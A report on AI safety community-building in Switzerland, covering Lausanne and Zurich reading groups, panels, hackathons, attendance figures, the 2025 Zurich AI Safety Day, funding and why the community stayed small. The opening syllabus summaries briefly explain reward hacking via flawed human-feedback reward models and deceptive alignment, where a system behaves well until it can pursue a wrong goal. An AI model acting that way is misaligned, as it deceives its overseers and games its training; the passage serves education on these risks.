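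**Week 2: specification gaming and the limits of human feedback.** A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could score well by covering the camera. Developers of language models try to avoid crude measures like this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. But people can prefer a confident or flattering answer over a correct one. The model may also find answers that score well only because the predictions are wrong.

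Week 3 covered inner alignment. A system may learn the wrong goal even if its reward is perfect. For example, if developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze and the exit is always in the top right corner, the program may learn to go to that corner instead, and nobody will notice until the exit moves. The session also covered mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system searches for ways to achieve a goal. If such a system has the wrong goal and understands that it is in training, it might behave well only until it can pursue that goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

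**Week 4: scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation.** Human feedback is of little use on tasks where people cannot tell whether an answer is right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on such tasks, for example by having one system look for errors in another's work. To study weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers train a more capable model on answers from a less capable one, then check whether it merely copies the weaker model's mistakes or does better. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

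Someone who came to every session would have spent two hours and 40 minutes reading. That is enough to learn the main terms and arguments, but not to start research. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes a comparable group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also had no homework but ran for eight weeks. It included an introduction to machine learning and sessions on AI policy, neither of which was among the four topics in Lausanne.

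### The Lausanne reading group, panels and talks

Safe AI Lausanne is more clearly connected to its university than the Zurich group is. Its parent body, EA Lausanne, is a non-profit association under Swiss law and appears in EPFL's *Associations list*. Listed associations are legally independent of EPFL, so being on the list does not make EPFL responsible for what they do.

Safe AI Lausanne's fortnightly reading group, which began in March 2026, meets on Wednesday evenings to discuss important papers and recent developments. It is open to everyone, although some knowledge of modern AI helps. Unlike the fellowship, it has no fixed end, and participants do not have to commit to a minimum number of sessions.

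The group's first documented events were larger and less technical. The panel on 5 December 2023 began with a short presentation on the state of AI by the moderator, Diego Dorn. Safe AI Lausanne had invited three speakers:

- Catherine Pugin, the canton of Vaud's delegate for digital affairs
- Lennig Pedron, the head of the Trust Valley initiative
- Johan Rochel, who taught the ethics and law of AI at EPFL

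One of the questions for them was what role students and scientists should play in dealing with the challenges of AI.

A second panel, Safe AI Lausanne's *AI Horizons*, followed on 11 March 2024. EPFL and ETH had announced the Swiss AI Initiative the previous December, along with Alps, a supercomputer for AI research. According to Safe AI Lausanne, the initiative was meant to make Switzerland a leading centre for transparent and trustworthy AI, and the students wanted researchers to discuss how to combine safety with innovation. The speakers included Carmela Troncoso, who led the initiative's research on the security of language models; Sabine Süsstrunk, president of the Swiss Science Council; Václav Volhejn of the company Lakera; and Konrad Seifert of the Simon Institute. EPFL listed the panel in its events calendar.

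The group attracted these senior speakers when it was only a few months old. Of the seven people on the two panels, only Seifert has a documented link to effective altruism, so the group was reaching well beyond the movement it came from. But the panels may not have influenced anyone's research. Troncoso, for example, was already working on the security of language models. No attendance figures were found for either panel.

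Another event was a remote talk by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, the executive director of CeSIA. Safe AI Lausanne's *Current challenges in the alignment techniques of foundation models* outlines his argument that AI models are becoming more general and more able to act independently, so future ones may fail in ways that today's do not. Ségerie planned to discuss how far existing safety techniques could deal with these new failures, and why safety also depends on outside auditors and the culture of the organisations that build AI. He also planned to introduce BELLS, CeSIA's tool for testing systems that supervise language models.

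### Hackathons at EPFL

Hackathons take more work than the other events because each team has to produce something in a weekend. EPFL was a local site for two hackathons, one on systems made up of several AIs and one on forecasting.

Lausanne AI Alignment invited participants in its *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL* to spend 48 hours looking for failures that arise only when several AI systems interact. For example, two pricing systems might learn to keep prices high together, although neither would do so alone. The judges would consider how well an entry demonstrated a risk, whether others could reproduce it and how original it was.

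The best entries could become part of a large report on multi-agent risk with the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report already had more than 35 co-authors, from institutions including Oxford, Harvard and DeepMind, and a team whose demonstration fitted into it would join them. It is unconfirmed whether any EPFL team succeeded. Comparing the report's author list with the names of the EPFL participants could help settle this.

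It is also unclear whether Lausanne AI Alignment was an earlier group, a separate one or another name for the people behind Safe AI Lausanne. Romain Graux hosted the hackathon but is not named as an organiser of any Safe AI Lausanne event described here.

The second hackathon, EA Lausanne's *AI Safety Forecasting Hackathon*, ran from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Its topic was predicting what AI will be able to do and when. Teams could build a forecasting model, design a way to monitor AI progress or write a policy brief. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was to give the opening talk. Participants did not need forecasting experience, and each team could get $400 in cloud computing credits.

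Every team had to submit a report, and the organisers recommended publishing the code. Hackathon entries should therefore be easier to trace than what people learned in a reading group. But the EPFL listing was written before the event, so it does not show how many teams took part or what they submitted.

### Sign-ups and attendance

Most of the figures for these groups come from Luma, a website where organisers announce events and collect registrations. Luma shows a number of people as "Going" before an event and "Went" afterwards.

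| Event | City | Number shown |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory evening with course presentation | Zurich | 53 Went |
| Introductory evening before the autumn | Zurich | 13 Going |
| Paper reading group on scheming | Zurich | 23 Went |
| Paper reading group on Mythos Preview | Zurich | 16 Went |
| Paper reading group on subliminal learning | Zurich | 12 Went |
| Machine learning study group | Zurich | 15 Went |
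| Remote talk by CeSIA's director | Lausanne | 29 Going |
| Four-week fellowship | Lausanne | 16 Went |
| Fortnightly reading group | Lausanne | 7 Went |

Luma probably changes the label to "Went" automatically once the start date has passed, without anyone counting attendees. The fellowship's page already showed "16 Went" on 12 April, four days before the last session, so the number cannot be a count of people who completed the course.

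Some people who register for a free event do not come, and others come without registering. If a third of the 23 people who signed up for the session on scheming had not come, about 15 of them would have attended. The fellowship's figure is probably a better guide to attendance than most, because the organisers asked people to sign up only if they could attend at least three of the four sessions. If all 16 had attended exactly three, the average session would have had 12 participants.

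The number also depends on when someone checks and which page they find. An earlier version of the *ML Bootcamp study group* listing showed 7 people instead of 15, though it may have been for a different meeting. Zurich AI Safety had 4 registrations for one paper reading session before it took place. Safe AI Lausanne announced its reading group on two pages with the same text, one showing "7 Went" and the other "1 Going". It also asked people to fill out a separate form, so both numbers may leave out some people who came.

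Adding up sign-ups across several events can also count the same person more than once. The three paper reading sessions in Zurich had 51 sign-ups in total, which could represent anywhere from 23 to 51 different people. Regular participants may matter more to a reading group than a large total, since they get to know each other and build on earlier discussions, but the totals don't show how many people returned.

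The introductory evening with 53 sign-ups was partly an advertisement for the six-week course, but no figures were found for how many of those who signed up then enrolled in the course, finished it or joined the paper reading group. The organisers could find out by comparing their registration lists, without surveying anyone.

### What became of the organisers

Organisers may gain more from a student group than attendees do, since they spend more time on it and meet the speakers. They are also easier to trace because some of their names are public.

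Diego Dorn, who moderated the first panel, may be linked to later AI safety research through BELLS. However, the listing for Ségerie's talk describes BELLS as a CeSIA project and does not mention Dorn, so it does not show whether he worked on it. Even if he did, he may already have been planning such work when he moderated the panel.

The Lausanne listings name different organisers at different times. Dorn appears in December 2023, and Ines Altemir Marinas and Agatha Duzan hosted Ségerie's undated talk. Such turnover is expected in a student group, since someone who started a two-year master's degree in autumn 2023, when Safe AI Lausanne was new, would normally have finished by autumn 2025. But many listings name only the group, so organisers who no longer appear may have continued.

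The dated events found under Safe AI Lausanne's name also have a two-year gap, between the panel in March 2024 and the start of the reading group. Ségerie's talk may fall within that period, and the forecasting hackathon at EPFL in autumn 2025 ran under EA Lausanne's name. The group may have become less active when its first organisers left, and new students may then have revived it. But the gap is weak evidence that the group stopped, because Safe AI Lausanne also shares events through a Telegram chat and some Luma pages may no longer be online.

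Being part of EA Lausanne probably makes the group easier to restart, because new students can take over an existing name and work within an established association instead of founding one.

The Zurich group has been organising events since at least 2022, longer than a typical master's degree, so it has probably continued after some of its students left. Its researchers and professionals may have helped, since they do not have to leave when a degree ends. The group wanted its first director to keep the talks, course and reading group running, hold volunteers to their commitments and step in when necessary. The post was due to start in May 2026 with money for 14 months, so without further funding the group would have to rely on volunteers again from July 2027.

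## The Zurich AI safety conferences: attendance and feedback

Zurich AI Safety and BlueDot Impact held the Zurich AI Safety Day at ETH Zurich on 27 September 2025. The idea came from a BlueDot Impact discussion group, and the conference is the largest event that Zurich AI Safety has helped to run. It lasted ten hours, drew more than 200 people from across Europe and received financial support from Open Philanthropy. The volunteers who organised it had experience of AI safety field-building but little of running conferences. Most of the figures come from an account posted afterwards by MariusWenk, a co-organiser who works for EA Switzerland.

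### Aims and programme

The organisers wanted to bring senior professionals and motivated newcomers into AI safety, connect organisations in Switzerland and the rest of Europe, and make it easier to keep recruiting in Zurich afterwards.

The organisers first invited organisations they already knew, then used those acceptances to persuade others. The registration page, BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day*, advertised more than 15 organisations, all looking for staff and collaborators. More than 20 came, including UK AISI, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Palisade Research. Over lunch, they had booths in an exhibition hall where participants could ask about jobs and projects.

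There were also 14 talks and workshops, and in the afternoon participants could choose between technical work, governance and careers. The technical topics advertised included interpretability and scalable oversight. The governance topics included controls on computing power, which governments could use to limit who can train the most advanced AI systems. On Sunday morning the organisers held a brunch for the speakers and the organisations' representatives, so that they could talk away from the crowd.

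### Who came

The organisers selected participants from more than 350 applicants. They aimed for 40% of participants to be new to AI safety, and 36.5% were. They counted professional researchers from outside AI safety as newcomers, so some of this group may have had long scientific careers. Participants were at many different career stages, and the largest group, early-career professionals, made up only 25.5% of the total.

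The organisers chose the mix of participants, so the share of newcomers among them does not show how well the conference attracted people from outside the field. The share among applicants would be better evidence, but the organisers did not publish it. They also did not publish a breakdown by country, which would show how many participants lived in Switzerland and might come to Zurich AI Safety's regular meetings.

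The Zurich AI Safety Day was small compared with other events that year. *Mapping the EA Community* (Timmerman, 2025) analysed 650 attendees of EAGx Amsterdam, a regional effective altruism conference. Five days after the Safety Day, Zurich hosted the AI+X Summit, a general AI conference for researchers, students and industry. *UZH.ai at the AI+X Summit 2025* (2025) advertised more than 2,000 participants, at least eight times as many as the Safety Day.

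### What the feedback supports

The 85 people who returned the feedback form gave the conference an average rating of 4.63 out of 5 and reported making about five meaningful new connections each. Of these respondents, 67% listed one-to-one networking among the most valuable parts of the day, 58% listed informal conversations and 50% listed the organisations' booths.

In-person participants in the 2022 summer programmes also expected to keep in touch with roughly five other fellows. Those fellows had spent weeks working together, so people at the conference probably had a looser standard for what counted as a connection.

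Respondents also compared the conference with other ways they could have used their time, and 74% of them (about 63 people) rated it at least three times as valuable. The comparison covers only how they would otherwise have spent one Saturday, so someone who would have stayed at home could truthfully give that rating even if the conference had no effect on their career.

The result that matters most for field-building is the 80% who decided on concrete next steps, which can only describe the people who answered. If their 85 responses were 34% of attendees, about 250 people attended:

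85 ÷ 0.34 = 250

Of the 85 who responded, 80% is 68 people.

| | People | Share of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Responded and had decided on next steps | 68 | 27% |
| Responded and had not | 17 | 7% |
| Did not respond | 165 | 66% |

The true share of attendees who decided on a next step is between 27%, if none of the 165 who did not respond decided on one, and 93%, if all of them did. The feedback alone cannot narrow this range. People who had a good day were probably more likely to fill out the form, so the share among those who did not respond is likely below 80%. If it was 40%, the overall share would be about 54%.

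The total of 250 is uncertain, because the organisers gave attendance only as "more than 200". They may have calculated the response rate from a list of accepted participants, some of whom did not attend. If 210 people attended, the 68 respondents would be 32% of them.

The career-stage figures probably come from a larger group than the 85, since no whole number of people out of 85 gives 25.5%. If so, the organisers have information on people who did not return the form, and could check, for instance, whether newcomers were less likely to respond.

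The organisers had also included exercises on setting goals and reflecting on the day in the opening and closing sessions, which participants discussed with their neighbours. This is a sensible way to help people plan what to do after the conference, but it also means that some may have reported a next step mainly because the organisers had asked them to think of one. These steps could range from sending an email to leaving a job.

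*Save the date* (Santos, mariuswenk and patrickwidmann, 2026), the announcement of the next conference, presented the 80% figure more firmly than the evidence supports. It stated that 80% of participants had left with concrete next steps, and another version added that these were steps for their AI safety careers. Neither version mentioned that only 85 people had answered. The announcement also called the conference the "Best Event in Swiss AI Weeks", a nationwide programme with more than 230 events that year, but did not mention that a local performance art group gave the award.

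No follow-up was found on what participants did after the conferences. One respondent had met possible doctoral supervisors, and another had found a direction after feeling lost. Six months later, the organisers could have asked the first respondent whether they had applied for a doctorate and the second what they were working on.

There is more evidence of progress on the aim of further recruitment in Zurich. Zurich AI Safety has since secured funding for its director, and its Luma calendar announced a three-day community retreat for July. The conference may have helped to convince funders, but the group was already seeking this money in 2025, and no funder has publicly explained the decision.

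### What went wrong

Most of the problems came from a lack of time. The organisers had prepared what they could, but they could not settle all the details with the venue until their funding was confirmed, only one month before the conference. In hindsight, they thought they had probably been a little impatient because AI was advancing so quickly.

The organisers could reserve rooms at ETH before they had any money, and mostly for free, because they had a recognised student organisation there. They did not name the organisation, which may have been Zurich AI Safety or a related student group. Other student groups had the same right, and one of them held an event in the same building on the day of the conference. Some participants had trouble finding their way, and the venue's staff had less time for the conference.

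The organisers also set up the event app late and did not show participants some of its networking features, which made it harder to find the right people to talk to. This may have been the most serious mistake, since respondents valued one-to-one networking most. The printed schedule was out of date by the day of the conference. When the programme changed, sessions were hard to move into the gaps because their lengths differed.

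The organisers had invited journalists and politicians to discuss the risks of AI, but none took part. Involving them was not one of the main aims, and the organisers did not know whether a different approach would have worked better. They recommended that other first-time organisers keep a financial reserve of up to 20%. They had one themselves only because the venue cost less than expected. They did not publish the budget, so the cost per participant is unknown.

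### A university symposium two days later

On Monday 29 September, researchers from UK AISI were at EPFL in Lausanne for an afternoon symposium on testing AI and the science of AI safety. EPFL (2025) listed its own AI Center and its language-processing laboratory as organisers, together with the institute. The programme contained talks on:

- the institute's current work
- how to test AI agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where their actions cannot affect anything outside
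- how people use AI to look for political information
- how to make evaluations of AI more scientific
- why it is hard to prevent misuse of services that let customers retrain a developer's language model

Afterwards, EPFL students could present posters of their own research over drinks.

The symposium was more like an ordinary academic event than the Zurich conference was. It had no careers track or booths, and the organisers did not select participants for their interest in AI safety. But only people with an EPFL email address could register, which excluded ETH students and engineers from Zurich companies. No attendance figure was found.

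The EPFL symposium matters for judging what the volunteers added, because it shows that a university could bring researchers from UK AISI, one of the best-known organisations at the Zurich conference, to Switzerland without a grassroots group among the organisers. EPFL students who wanted to meet them therefore had an opportunity besides the Zurich conference. The institute may have combined the two events into one trip, in which case either event could have made the other easier to arrange, but no source confirms this.

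### One cause or many

The organisers ran conferences on AI safety rather than on effective altruism in general. The movement's main international conferences are called EA Global, and the smaller ones run by local organisers are called EAGx. In *How cause-area specific conferences can strengthen the EA community*, MariusWenk argued that AI safety also needs its own conferences.

The argument for separate AI safety conferences starts from the growth of AI safety within effective altruism. As AI takes up more of the discussion in local groups, less time is left for other causes and for the movement's principles. Meanwhile, AI specialists with no interest in effective altruism have to go through the movement to get into AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports local groups, has responded to the first problem by putting principles first again. MariusWenk agreed with this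 decision but expected AI safety to lose some support as a result, which separate conferences could replace.

People curious about AI who look through local event listings are more likely to notice a conference with AI in its name than one about effective altruism, and they can attend without identifying with the movement. Those who meet at an AI safety conference may also come to see themselves as part of that field, rather than feeling they have joined effective altruism, as they might at an EAGx. A large AI event could also attract local researchers, politicians and AI company staff.

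*Focusing on Career & Cause Movement Building* makes a related case for groups organised around a profession or cause. Such groups may offer more to experienced people, who can then mentor others. This fits the Zurich organisers' wish to recruit senior people. The organisers reported that both senior and early-career newcomers found the advice on changing careers very valuable.

More than 20 organisations came to the 2025 conference. Some of their representatives rated it more useful than an EAGx but less than an EA Global, and a few rated it above both. That is a good result for a first attempt by volunteers, although the organisers did not say how many representatives they had asked. The organisers hoped to attract politicians but failed. It is unknown whether the conference's name attracted people who would have avoided an effective altruism event, but the organisers could find out by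 asking applicants how they heard of the conference and whether they had been to an effective altruism event before.

The separation from effective altruism was also mostly in name. The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team shared the planning materials it gives to organisers of EA events, the main funder was a long-standing supporter of the movement, and MariusWenk was on EA Switzerland's staff. An AI safety conference might have been much harder to organise without this support.

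EA Switzerland objected that recruiting people by cause can make them less willing to change course. Its co-director at the time, Alix Pham, had spoken at *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion*, a 2023 event on the advantages and disadvantages of organising around effective altruism or around a single cause. The objection also applies to conferences, because hardly anyone at a conference on AI has a reason to ask whether a participant would do more good in biosecurity. A forum user who supported separate AI safety groups suggested making such conferences less insular by inviting organisations from other causes to set up booths.

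The strength of the objection depends partly on how confident someone is that AI is the most important cause. *Should the EA community be cause-first or member-first?* describes a cause-first strategy, whose main goal is to get more people working on the most important causes. An organiser who follows this strategy and is confident that AI ranks first loses little by holding a conference on AI alone, while a less confident organiser has more reason to want participants to meet people who chose other causes.

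MariusWenk proposed the new conferences as an addition to the general effective altruism ones, and did not want AI safety to break away from effective altruism. People who enter through either community could benefit from getting to know the other. But volunteers and grants are limited, and in Switzerland the same few people might have to organise both.

A reader agreed that general conferences were healthy but found it "absolutely wild" that no large, recurring conference on existential safety and AI existed. MariusWenk replied that the Zurich conference was not a recurring event yet. There are regular meetings on related subjects. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* (2026), for example, advertised a day of talks and posters on 5 October for researchers, industry leaders and students. Its theme, how to build AI that people can rely on when the stakes are high, overlaps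 with existential risk but is much broader.

### Plans for November 2026

The organisers want to repeat the event with the Swiss AI Safety Days, due to take place at ETH Zurich on 7 and 8 November 2026. As of early October, Santos and colleagues hope for more than 300 participants and more than 30 organisations. The 2025 response rate implies that roughly 250 people attended that year, so 300 would be an increase of only a fifth, but each person could attend for two days instead of one.

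The programme is to cover technical research, governance, field-building and careers, with more time for networking and career conversations. Santos and colleagues considered it crucial that they had more organisers and more time than in 2025. They announced the dates on 16 July, almost four months ahead and before registration opened. They did not name a funder or say whether they had already secured the money.

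The new date puts the conference outside Swiss AI Weeks, which ran from 1 September to 4 October in 2026, according to Moneycab's *Die Swiss {ai} Weeks gehen am 1. September zum zweiten Mal* (2026). The conference will therefore not get the attention that came with being part of a national programme. However, Switzerland is preparing to host an international AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, which may make politicians and journalists more willing to come than they were in 2025.

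## Why the community stayed small: the explanations tested

Pivotal Research said it moved its fellowship to London mainly because Switzerland's network was small. The network is small in total, but in 2019 Switzerland had more effective altruists per capita than almost any other country. Any explanation therefore has to account for why a country with plenty of interest could not keep its main research programme.

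### Small compared with what?

Nobody has published a count of the people in Switzerland who work on AI safety or want to, so this section uses figures for effective altruism as a proxy. EA Switzerland reports roughly 200 active members, or about 23 per million inhabitants, based on the 8,670,300 residents given in the Federal Statistical Office's *Switzerland in 23 infographics* (2022). Other national associations may define an active member differently, so a survey that asks the same questions in every country allows a better comparison.

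The research organisation Rethink Priorities analyses a regular survey of the effective altruism movement. Its *EA Survey 2019* lists Switzerland among the five countries with the most respondents relative to population, along with New Zealand, Norway, Australia and the UK. Respondents lived in 60 countries, so the Swiss community was large by this measure.

*Number of EAs per capita by country* (OscarD, 2024) made a similar comparison with 2022 data, and readers raised several problems with it. David Moss, who works on the survey, warned that a small country can enter or leave the top of the ranking depending on whether five people respond or none. Another reader suspected that small countries have closer-knit communities, whose members are more likely to fill out a survey. Switzerland is large enough that a handful of answers matters less, but active local groups could still have raised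 its rate.

A third reader found that national income per person predicted most of the differences between countries. Estonia, New Zealand, Israel and the UK had more respondents than expected for their income. The reader did not mention Switzerland, so its high rate may be typical of a rich country.

Switzerland looks small next to the main centres of the movement. In the 2024 survey, 6.7% of respondents lived in London. Switzerland had a smaller share than the Netherlands, which came fourth among countries with 5.8%. The country therefore had fewer respondents than London, which has about the same number of inhabitants.

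In 2022, CHERI's summer programme had 21 fellows and Cambridge's had 24, although Cambridge received about eight times as many applications. The numbers of places diverged later, when CHERI's successor left Switzerland and the Cambridge programme continued with larger grants.

The Zurich conference, the new director's post and EA Switzerland's larger staff suggest growth in 2025 and 2026. Santos and colleagues reported that organisers elsewhere in Europe were copying the conference's format. But the larger conference planned for November 2026 has not happened yet, and EA Switzerland has no earlier membership figure to compare with the 200. Interest in AI has grown in most countries, so the Swiss groups may be growing without catching up with London.

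### Interested students

Surveys from 2019 and 2024 provide evidence against the explanation that Switzerland had too few interested students. In the 2019 survey, the number of effective altruists in Switzerland was not low for its population. In the 2024 survey, students made up at least a third of effective altruists in both Switzerland and France, the highest shares among the main countries.

The evidence for a shortage of students is that CHERI had few applicants in 2022 compared with the programmes at Stanford and Cambridge. But those programmes probably drew many of their applicants from outside their own universities, so the difference reflects how well known the programmes were as much as the supply of students in each place. A shortage of students already committed to the field is more plausible, and the lower career estimates of CHERI's fellows are consistent with it.

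Language may play a small part. The survey's organisers and most of the movement's writers work in English. A reader of OscarD's post calculated that English-speaking OECD countries averaged 4.0 respondents per million inhabitants in 2022, compared with 3.0 in other OECD countries. EA Switzerland considers English less of an obstacle in its own community, where most members have already moved between countries.

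Estonia shows that a community of this size depends little on a large student population. The country has just over a million inhabitants but supplied 1.9% of respondents in 2024. One organiser there credited luck, a few active people early on and success in getting members to answer the survey. The group had run the usual introductory course, career course and public events. Another reader said that most recruits in Norway came from a single technical university, where the community had been strong for ten years. ETH Zurich and EPFL could in principle be similar sources of recruits in Switzerland.

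These cases also suggest chance as a cause, which the Swiss organisers did not list. A community may grow only because a few people happened to start a group and stayed with it for years.

### High pay and high costs

EA Switzerland's 2024 strategy calls the salaries and benefits at companies such as Google, Meta and IBM a "very powerful magnet" for talented people. The association thought the pull was particularly strong for engineers from ETH Zurich and EPFL, but also saw it in social science and policy, where Geneva's international organisations compete for the same people.

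The association thought high pay also has advantages, because people with savings can afford to leave a job and start a project, and those who stay in theirs can donate. EA Switzerland saw potential for a local donor network to fund Swiss projects. But it also thought Swiss culture values security so highly that people take fewer risks than their finances allow.

High pay alone is not enough to keep a community small. Technology companies in the San Francisco Bay Area also pay very well, yet the area had more survey respondents than any other city in 2019 and was second only to London in 2024. An engineer there can leave a technology company for an AI safety organisation without moving house. High pay probably limits a community's growth more where few local employers offer AI safety work.

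The survey counts people who identify with effective altruism, though, not those who changed jobs. A software engineer in Zurich can come to every meetup and still turn down a job in AI safety because it pays less. To measure this, EA Switzerland could count how many of the people it has advised on their careers received an offer in AI safety, and ask those who declined why. It has not published any such figures.

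The association's second argument is that Zurich is expensive. Someone who lives there and works remotely for a foreign organisation needs a higher salary than a colleague in a cheaper city, so the organisation may prefer to hire elsewhere. Local projects also get less staff time for the same grant.

The summer programme's move gives little reason to think that high costs kept the community small, since it went to another expensive city and Pivotal did not mention costs as a reason. The volunteers behind the Zurich conference got most of their rooms for free, so costs are more likely to hold back organisations with salaried staff.

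Blackpool, an English seaside town, is better evidence that costs matter. In 2019 it ranked third for respondents per inhabitant among cities with at least ten respondents, behind Oxford and Cambridge. Rethink Priorities attributed this partly to the EA Hotel, which gave people cheap lodging while they worked on projects. The hotel brought people to a town without a leading university or an AI company. It also gave them something to do together, so it is unclear how much of its effect was due to the low cost alone.

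### Low emigration and local jobs

EA Switzerland listed low emigration among the difficulties it faces. People seem reluctant to leave once they have settled, it argued, because they are financially secure and live well. Yet if few members leave, a community should grow. When a fixed share of members leaves each year, the size of a group settles at

size = new members per year ÷ share who leave each year

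A group that gains 25 people and loses half its members each year levels off at 50. If it loses only 10% a year, it levels off at 250. Low emigration on its own would therefore make the Swiss community larger.

Members' ties to Switzerland can explain the small number of people working on AI safety only if the country also has few such jobs, or if people do not want to switch to them. Settled members then neither move abroad for a job in the field nor take one at home. In its strategy, the association said that it lacked local projects that could draw people away from less useful jobs.

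Emigration from Switzerland is probably not low. Swissinfo reported that 190,500 people moved to Switzerland in 2022 and 120,400 left. The Local's *Why so many foreign residents end up leaving Switzerland* (2025) reports that about 90,000 foreign nationals left each year between 2013 and 2022, a rate well above the EU average. Foreign nationals make up about 26% of the population, or some 2.25 million people, so roughly 4% of them left each year. Most of EA Switzerland's community came from abroad, so the rate for foreign nationals is a better guide to how many of its members leave than the rate for the whole population.

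The association's evidence was the 2022 survey, in which almost twice as many respondents lived in Switzerland as came from there. This ratio measures the balance between arrivals and departures, so it can be high in a country that many people leave, as long as more arrive.

The 2024 survey gives a way to separate the two. Of the respondents who lived in Switzerland, 62% came from another country, most often Germany and then France. No other country had such a high share. In the general population, according to de Boer, in *Switzerland has one of the highest proportions of expats in Europe*, 28.8% of residents were born abroad. Combining the 62% with the ratio from 2022 gives a rough estimate of how many Swiss respondents had emigrated:

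| For every 100 respondents living in Switzerland | Number |
|---|---|
| Came from another country | 62 |
| Came from Switzerland | 38 |
| Respondents from Switzerland, wherever they lived | about 50 |
| Of these, living abroad | about 12 |

About a quarter of the respondents from Switzerland therefore lived in another country. The estimate mixes figures from two years and rests on small numbers. It also leaves out foreigners who came to Switzerland and moved on. For example, a German who studied at ETH and then took a job in London would appear in the survey as a German living in the UK.

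The evidence from Geneva contradicts the claim of low emigration more directly, since between a third and two thirds of EA Geneva's core members were leaving each year. Both accounts could be true if employees with good jobs and families stay for decades while students and people on short contracts leave.

A shortage of local jobs in AI safety could keep settled people in other work and lead mobile people to move where the jobs are. It would also explain the departures from Geneva that Gooen of the Long-Term Future Fund noted in 2021, and why the employers Pivotal names for its alumni are mostly British and American. The 2019 survey suggests a similar pattern in effective altruism in general, as 24% of respondents in the UK had worked at an organisation in the movement, compared with 15% overall.

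The job-shortage explanation is hard to disprove because it fits people who stay as well as people who leave. The shortage may also be partly a result of the small community, since organisations open offices where suitable people already live. Switzerland does have some employers, such as Apollo Research and Google DeepMind in Zurich and the Simon Institute in Geneva. A count of AI safety vacancies in Switzerland, with the number filled by people already living there, would show how severe the shortage is, but no such count was found.

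### Student turnover

Groups that depend on students are likely to lose their organisers every few years and go quiet when nobody takes over. The gap in Safe AI Lausanne's dated events may have been one of these quiet periods, while the Zurich group, which also has non-student members, shows no obvious break.

EA Switzerland considered relying more on long-term residents and training them as leaders. The association also wanted more dinners, outings and joint projects, so that friendships would hold a group together. It had not decided whether this approach should become its main local strategy.

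Turnover alone cannot explain why Switzerland differs from other places. Oxford and Cambridge also lose students every year, yet they led the 2019 ranking of cities by respondents per inhabitant. But Oxford graduates who want to stay in the field have had employers nearby, and those in Cambridge can reach London in about an hour by train. Graduates in Lausanne are more likely to leave either the city or the field. Turnover probably harms a community most when there are few local jobs.

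### Dependence on one funder

The Swiss groups rely heavily on Open Philanthropy, which exposes organisers to one funder's timetable and priorities. For example, funding for the 2025 conference was confirmed late.

However, the programmes at Cambridge and Stanford had the same funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave Cambridge far more. The first Cambridge grant dates to March 2022, according to the entry *Existential Risk Alliance* in the grants list of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money.

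| Programme | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | $286,500 in two grants | Not given | Student research on global catastrophic risks |
| Cambridge | $509,543 | March 2022 | Student research on reducing existential risk |
| Cambridge | $822,620 | January 2023 | Student research on reducing existential risks |
| Cambridge | $1,015,101 | January 2024 | Research on reducing risks from advanced AI |
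| Stanford | $400,000 | June 2022 | Summer fellowships |

The Swiss figure and the first Cambridge amount come from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists the 2024 grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists the Stanford grant. The three Cambridge grants total about $2.35 million, eight times the Swiss total, but they cover three years, and the last funded a programme only on AI. The EA Forum gives a figure of nearly $750,000 for Cambridge by July 2022, which is more than the March grant and probably includes another one.

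Cambridge also received a grant for its student group's expenses in December 2023. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* lists the amount as both $50,006 and about $31,263, and notes that it changed in September 2025. Open Philanthropy's known grants include no comparable grant to a Swiss student group, although EA Switzerland may have passed on some of its own funding to such groups.

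The 2022 grants came to about $21,200 per fellow at Cambridge and $12,100 at Stanford. The two Swiss grants gave CHERI at most $13,600 per fellow for the summer of 2022, and less if they also paid for other summers. Stanford attracted four times as many applications as CHERI without a clearly larger grant per fellow, so money does not explain the whole difference between the programmes. Money may have helped Cambridge, but Open Philanthropy may also have given Cambridge more because it already attracted more applicants.

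Dependence on Open Philanthropy should harm AI safety groups less than general effective altruism groups. EA Switzerland noted that the funder's global health side did little to support general community-building. Zurich AI Safety now has money for a director, while the effective altruism group in Geneva has no regular programme. This fits the idea that the funder's priorities mattered, but two groups are too few to prove it.

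Funding for this work has also grown. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, an organisation that supports student AI safety groups. Swiss groups may benefit, but they would still depend on the same funder. The Simon Institute raised large sums elsewhere, but mostly from the FTX-funded Future Fund, which no longer exists.

### The move to London

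The loss of Pivotal's summer programme does not explain why the community was small, since Pivotal moved because the network was already small. If the move had then done serious damage, activity should have fallen from 2024 onwards, but the largest conference that the Zurich group has helped to run took place in 2025.

Even with the conference, Switzerland may still have lost potential members of its AI safety community when Pivotal left. A fellowship in Geneva would have brought about 20 researchers to the country each summer, and some might have stayed or worked with local groups, though conference attendance cannot show how many. Other organisers could have started a new fellowship after Pivotal left, but no record was found of anyone trying.

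### A European network

In a 2025 proposal, a field-builder who planned to start the work from Zurich argued that European groups need to cooperate more closely because London and Berkeley have strong communities while people elsewhere remain scattered, and because it has become harder for people from the rest of Europe to work in the UK. They wanted an organisation that would do for AI safety what the Centre for Effective Altruism does for effective altruism groups.

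The network would have three levels:

1. **Local groups** would give people regular contact in person, mostly through volunteers.
2. **National organisations** would connect those groups with universities, companies and politicians, and run courses in the local language.
3. **An international body** would collect resources, distribute money and start groups in countries that had none.

The author considered the national level the most important and described several ways to reach it. The UK government put £100 million into its AI safety institute. In Bulgaria, a few volunteers started with nationwide courses in 2024 and later began building a group in Sofia. EA Switzerland grew out of a local group in Geneva. The author preferred this last route for AI safety, because a local group takes few resources to start and shows whether anyone is interested.

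An international body would not need large sums to start groups. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gives each of its student groups about $1,000 a year in basic funding, even in countries where it has no national organisation. A European Network for AI Safety already exists, but the author thought it lacked the money and strong national partners to become such a body.

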